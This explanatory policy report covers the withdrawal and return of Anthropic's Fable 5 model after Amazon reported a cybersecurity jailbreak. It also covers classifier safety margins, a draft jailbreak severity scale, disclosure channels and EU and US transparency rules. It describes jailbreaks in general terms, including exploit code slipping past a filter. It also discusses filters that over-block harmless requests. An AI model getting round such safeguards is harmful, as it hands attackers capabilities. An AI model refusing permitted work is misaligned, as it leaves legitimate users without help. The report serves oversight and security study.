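The hidden limits would have made Fable 5 especially hard to evaluate. Anthropic could report how often Fable 5 switched to a fallback model during Terminal-Bench because the software recorded each switch. An independent team testing Fable 5's ability to build AI systems would have had no record of when the limits applied. The team might have underestimated the model, just as a tester could have underestimated GPT-5.3-Codex when OpenAI switched models silently. That would be a serious error for anyone studying whether AI could speed up its own development, the risk Anthropic gave as its reason for the limits.

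Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens. Because the limit was hidden, customers had no reason to question the bill or try a cheaper model. They might have paid more by repeating questions in the hope of better answers.

Users who were wrongly flagged had no reason to appeal because they could not see that it had happened. Anthropic could still look for mistakes itself, and it keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. But a reviewer who sees only a request may not know whether it came from a rival lab or a university course, and a user who doesn't know she was flagged won't know to explain.

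Visible mistakes are easier to report and fix. By the time Understanding AI published its article about the "What is protein?" fallback, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. Anthropic may have found the mistake on its own, but if the limit had been hidden, the journalist who asked would have seen only a disappointing answer.

A provider can tell the user that a filter acted and a different model answered, while keeping the filter's exact threshold and training examples secret. It could also delay notices by a day, or send the account owner a weekly count. Delayed notices would help an attacker less than immediate ones, but would still let customers discard suspect results and appeal. They would not help someone who had to act on the answer immediately.

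Later changes suggest that a visible filter can be narrowed after launch. Anthropic now charges for early refusals in categories where false positives are rare enough, including requests about competing AI models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity and not at all on biology and chemistry. Part of the reason is that Anthropic considers Opus 5 less risky in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that this more capable successor to Fable 5 still has extra safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity.

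## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card to say that it would no longer hide one of the model's limits. That evening, Amazon called Trump administration officials to report that its researchers had found a way past a different safeguard, the filter for cybersecurity requests. By Friday night Fable 5 was offline for all users, and it stayed offline until 1 July.

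### The order and the shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic.

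Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m., the caller gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

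The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

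Anthropic's other models kept working. If the software firm in the hospital example had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have had to move to one of them on a Friday night with almost no warning.

The models returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, but he did not lift the controls on Fable 5. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards.

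### What each side says happened

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's account on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" issued the order and would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

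In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It didn't think this justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

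Both sides agree that the government wanted Fable 5 fixed or withdrawn and that Anthropic left it running, but they disagree about how much Anthropic knew at the time. If officials spent Friday morning explaining the problem, the 90-minute deadline came at the end of a negotiation. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had no sign before the warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat, which would mean it had 90 minutes to respond to a danger nobody had described.

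Some people suspected that the government had motives other than the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in talks about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the concern was objective, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The government's motive matters for judging its conduct but does not affect how dangerous the jailbreak was.

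### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose.

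Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether giving foreigners access to the model is an export at all. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and a Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that users can still extract the model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself worries about. The essay responds that the rules on this kind of release exclude finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

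Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's advice, because legislators sometimes write an existing power into law to remove doubt.

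Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, since the rules for such letters didn't require it. The letter went out within a day of Amazon's call, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick. However, Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test the safeguards before launch.

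Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It could point to a government decision, a date and a legal basis, whereas users rarely have anything comparable to challenge when a filter blocks an answer.

### The outside reviewer

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report and that nothing in it should have led to an export order.

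By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She regarded the results as routine defensive work, and argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence. Mythos was alarming because it could find flaws that nobody had noticed, and known or planted flaws are a poor test of that ability, so the report seems to be weak evidence of a new danger.

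Her opinion is informed, but Anthropic chose her, and readers have no second reviewer's opinion to compare it with. Kahn cites an unnamed official's complaint, which Axios first reported, that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The complaint may help explain the anger in Washington, but it isn't evidence against her technical points.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

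### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested whether other models could match the results in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If this is right, an attacker gained nothing from these answers that wasn't already available elsewhere, which is a strong argument against treating the answers themselves as dangerous. But a test that every model passes can't measure how far ahead the best one is. To find out whether the bypass was dangerous, someone would have to try it on a task that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't describe such an experiment.

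Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and published no success rates. A model that finds a flaw on every attempt and one that finds it once in 20 attempts could both count as able to find it.

The government was worried about what the filter was still blocking, whereas Anthropic was measuring what had got through, so both could have been right about the same report. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

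### "No universal jailbreak"

In both June statements, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

Both statements can be true. UK AISI progressed from getting the jailbreak to work on one message to getting it to work through a long task. That shows how far into an interaction the jailbreak keeps working, not how many kinds of prohibited request it unlocks. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds it unlocks, and Anthropic had called it only progress towards a universal jailbreak.

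The result still makes Anthropic's statement less reassuring. Even if it covers only a few kinds of attack, a jailbreak that works throughout a long task is more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer. The statement also reflects only what testers had found by June, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the lead author of the terminology cited at the start, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) concludes that the industry has to manage jailbreaks as it manages software flaws. The proof doesn't establish how long it takes to find a prompt that works or what that prompt would make the model do. A government can therefore reasonably ask a company to block a particular jailbreak,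 but no company can promise that there won't be another.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin", and for Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.3 or more. A request for ransomware scores 0.9, while a request to search a program for well-known flaws scores 0.4. A jailbreak that lowers each score by 0.2 gets the search request through, because it now scores 0.2, but the ransomware request still scores 0.7 and is blocked. With a threshold of 0.8, the same jailbreak would also get the ransomware request through.

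Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others, and one that reduced the ransomware request's score to 0.1 would defeat both settings. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only into the margin, and classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

A filter with a large safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives people more chances to find a version of one that it lets through. A stricter filter can therefore produce more reports of jailbreaks while giving better protection. Someone who sees the model refuse a request and then answer it can't tell whether the request was dangerous or Anthropic had blocked it only as a precaution.

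In July, Anthropic published a list of what the filter is supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
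| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The hospital administrator's question about a suspicious script belongs in the last row, so blocking it would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. That standard is more favourable to her than the April system prompt for Opus 4.7, which ruled out such explanations.

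The list also complicates Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak. Identifying flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, as Anthropic said, but writing code to exploit one looks more like exploit development, which is in the high-risk category. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit. Even if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the filter let through something it was meant to stop.

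### The filter that brought Fable 5 back

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its post.

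A rate of 99% leaves some room for persistence. If each attempt had exactly a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

The true chance should be lower, since Anthropic reports a rate above 99% and could notice an account that kept trying. The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, not variations that someone might develop in response to the new filter.

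Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's own tests. If the comparison with weaker models is sound, the new filter does little to stop an attacker from getting these results. The filter would be valuable if the jailbreak technique could also have reached abilities that only Mythos 5 has, but Anthropic denies that it did. The filter met the government's demand, but there is only weak evidence that it made anyone safer.

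Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model restricted coding tasks more than before and blocked basic biology questions. Resilient Cyber reported that when its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks for his article, the software switched him to Opus 4.8.

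Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, so her first prediction was too pessimistic, but the extra false positives support the second. After the model returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic soon relaxed the rule for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July. According to the system card, Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. It may not look for them in compiled programs, where the skill is more useful to attackers. Anthropic could justify the difference because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds.

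Anthropic also announced a revision to the biology filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filter was unrelated to the export order but had drawn many complaints since the launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's July post included a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

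The rating depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
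- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

Capability gain comes first and can settle the matter alone:

if capability gain = 0, the level is CJS-0

otherwise, total = capability gain + breadth + ease + discoverability

The total corresponds to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could block the jailbreak soon, or if it became worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. A company therefore cannot argue an embarrassing level down, although it can still influence the four scores that produce the total.

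Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been real, and the assessors would have gone on to score the other three axes. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so if the same jailbreak found it today, the capability gain and the level would both be 0, even though the model did the same thing.

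This is a sensible way to judge how much danger one jailbreak adds, but all the ratings could drop while the total risk rises. If one developer released a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers would have a new tool, and they would gain less capability from jailbreaking any similar model.

According to Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, the jailbreak added little or no capability. If so, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's worldwide withdrawal would rate CJS-0 or not much higher. A government that accepted the scale but distrusted Anthropic's comparison could assign a different level, so the rating also depends on who does the scoring.

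### Reactions to the scale

Resilient Cyber welcomed the idea but warned against repeating the history of CVSS, the system that rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For years, the US government used CVSS scores to decide how quickly agencies had to fix flaws. It has since replaced that rule with one that takes circumstances into account, because a flaw's score alone doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters.

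The four CJS axes have a similar gap, because none of them covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an assistant that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should own the scale by which others judge their models. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. He isn't neutral, since he is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

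The scale also gained some outside support in August, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) backed it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and urged other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That may refer to CJS-4, but security teams used "critical" long before the scale existed. If it does refer to CJS-4, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at level 3.

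### A government process

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Most of the proposal's four axes overlap with Anthropic's four.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
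| How widely people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because it would have captured UK AISI's progress from a single message to agentic work, which is lost when the only question is whether a jailbreak is universal. Anthropic's draft is more precise about scoring, because CNAS describes its axes in words and doesn't combine them into a level.

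The larger difference is who makes the assessment. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide when the public can learn of it. The government would then choose a response to match the severity, which could be asking for a fix, limiting access to verified users or shutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. The two agencies would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

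Under such a process, the government would have run the comparison with weaker models itself before acting. That would have answered the main objection to Anthropic's figures. But it might have taken days, and officials who believed the threat was urgent would have wanted a way to restrict the model in the meantime. CNAS doesn't set a time limit or say what should happen to the model while the agencies investigate.

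### Where to report a jailbreak

Amazon could get its findings to senior officials within hours, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most people who find a jailbreak have nowhere safe to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so they know the system well but also have an interest in changing it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead offers feedback tools inside its products, but these have no field for explaining how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a record of a known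 danger could help someone prove negligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need permission to disclose even problems the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

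Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak for weapons questions could help an attacker before the company has blocked it. This reason is much weaker after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.

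After the export order, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 that meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but it promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the stricter terms still apply to weapons jailbreaks, and conclude that Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of outside pressure rather than a difference in risk. The timing supports their conclusion, though weapons jailbreaks may also be harder to describe safely.

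They eventually want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them by a common standard, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They would model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

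A clearinghouse would not necessarily have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown. Amazon easily found someone to listen, but there was no rating that both Anthropic and the government would accept. A clearinghouse could provide one only if officials were willing to wait for it.

### Anthropic's commitments to the government

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

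When the model returned, Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers will help the agencies test them. The company said it would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes. It also promised to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to work towards a common voluntary standard for all developers.

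In June, early testing of the safeguards might have let government testers find Amazon's technique before the public had the model, or at least given them their own results to compare with Amazon's report. But Anthropic made these promises while seeking the return of its products, and it didn't specify how long testers would have or what would happen if they objected to a release.

The order also provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July, according to Moussouris. It coordinates finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. This is separate from handling jailbreaks, although a jailbroken model could be used to find some of the flaws.

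OpenAI also restricted access to its models, but at the government's request rather than under an export order. On 26 June, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with officials. It released the models more widely in July. At the House hearing that month, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

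## What laws, purchasing rules and published prompts reveal about these safeguards

The export order cut off users' access to Fable 5 but didn't require Anthropic to publish anything about its filters. Other rules require companies to disclose how they control their models, though often to officials or business customers rather than to the people whose requests a filter blocks.

| Rule | Companies it covers | Who gets information about safeguards | Maximum penalty |
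|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Authorities and businesses that build on the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
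| Illinois SB 315 | The same group | The public, with redactions, and an outside auditor, without them | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Lawmakers aimed most of these rules at companies that train large models. Most of them would not apply to Lakera, which sells a filter but not a model, or to the software firm in the hospital example.

### What European officials can find out

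The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU, and gives the developer extra duties. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

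The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires developers to document how they trained, tested and evaluated a model. They must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

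The software firm could therefore expect some documentation from its model supplier, but the hospital administrator could not. Article 53 doesn't mention filters or system prompts, but an annex to the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to describe, where applicable, how the system's software components feed into each other. A filter between the user and the model seems to be one of those components, but developers have to give this description only to the authorities.

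*Article 55* (unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the extra duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must test these models with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, serious incidents are events such as deaths, major damage and breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a filter that wrongly blocked a student's chemistry question would not normally qualify. Officials must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information in these reports.

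Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it should use safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, which may include filtering requests and answers, and describe them in a report to the AI Office. They publish a summary of the report only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out details that would weaken a safeguard if published.

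The code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes this measure. These thresholds are different from a filter's, so a company could meet the requirement without disclosing the score at which its filter blocks a request.

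The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the provision that lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a company risks a fine if it doesn't respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order a recall.

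The Commission could use these powers to obtain details that no customer sees, such as the share of weapons questions a filter catches. It would find it harder to justify asking how often the filter blocks harmless requests, because the duties for systemic-risk models concern the harm a model might do rather than wrongful refusals. Even if the Commission got an answer, confidentiality rules could prevent it from sharing that answer with the people whose requests the filter had blocked.

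### Whether a blocked user can demand reasons

No EU rule clearly gives chatbot users the right to know why a filter blocked or altered a particular request. The AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers only decisions that a deployer makes using certain high-risk systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

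If a bank used a high-risk system to assess the administrator's credit and refused her a loan, she could ask the bank how the system contributed to the decision. A help assistant that declines to explain a script is not on the list of high-risk systems, and its refusal is seldom a decision about her in the way a loan refusal is.

An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the AI Act's right matters only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't already provide one. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic behind fully automated decisions, but again only if the effects are legal or similarly significant. One blocked question would rarely meet that test, though someone who lost an account she needed for work would have a better case.

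The GDPR also lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A safety flag on a user's account might count as personal data, so a request could reveal it. The user would still have to suspect that the flag existed, and the provider might argue that disclosing it would help people evade the filter.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires services that store content for their users to give reasons when they remove that content or suspend an account for breaking the rules. Whether a chatbot is such a service is unsettled. Even if it is, the duty fits a suspended account much better than an answer that the provider has made less useful without telling the user.

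### What US agencies can ask before they buy

The US government can demand information as a customer. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets conditions for federal agencies that buy language models. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued it to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

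Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. None of these has to include the system prompt or describe the filters in detail.

If an agency thinks it needs more, it can ask for any of the following:

- instructions in the system prompt, especially on how the model should answer when reliable information is missing or contradictory
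- the types of answer that filters restrict
- the results of tests for bias, accuracy and helpfulness
- changes made to comply with another government's rules
- any filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to another company's model

The last item is unusual because the other rules in the table focus on the developer. If the administrator worked at a federal veterans' hospital, the hospital could ask the software firm which instructions and filters it had placed around the model. But Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn from a reseller about the model itself depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The hospital might get a full account of the firm's filter and very little about the developer's.

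Extra questions also have to bear directly on truthfulness or neutrality. Vought says truthfulness would probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example. A hospital buying an assistant for similar work could reasonably ask whether a safeguard made its answers less accurate. It would find it harder to justify asking how often the malware filter blocks harmless requests, since a refusal isn't an untrue answer. Questions about deliberately weakened answers, like those Fable 5 gave at launch, fit the memorandum better, because agencies can ask about actions during training that affect a model's factual accuracy.

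The neutrality principle has an exception that could encourage disclosure. Developers must not intentionally build ideological judgments into answers unless the user asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company could therefore argue that publishing an instruction makes it acceptable. No other rule in the table makes an instruction's legality depend on whether users can see it.

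An agency must write its main requirements into the contract as conditions for payment, so that it can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Losing a federal contract could cost a large supplier more than a state fine. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish what they learn, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can.

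Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) cites the memorandum in its May acquisition letter on the principles.

### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

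A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, how it applies them, and how it uses outsiders to check whether they work.

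Much of this makes existing practice mandatory. METR found that 12 companies had published safety policies by December 2025. All 12 described measures to prevent misuse of released models, but only nine said when they would hold back a release. California's legislature cited such inconsistency as a reason for the law.

A developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must list the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on them, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments. They can do this in a system card. A developer that later made its filter stricter, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5, would probably not need a new report, because the law defines a model by its training and the filter is separate software.

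Illinois used many of the same definitions in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026), five days after Fable 5 returned. The law requires yearly outside audits, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says are the first that any US law has required of these developers.

The audits start on 1 January 2028 under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

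The law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor could discover that a filter described in the framework had been switched off for a month. A customer could not learn this from a system card. But the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a company that promised only "appropriate filtering" would give the auditor little to test and would pass more easily than one with a precise framework.

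Developers in both states can redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The thresholds and training examples of a weapons filter would be obvious candidates for redaction. Developers must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for at least five years. In Illinois, the attorney general has a right only to the redacted audit report. The law also exempts any unredacted copies the attorney general holds from public-records requests, so legislators presumably expected the office to receive some.

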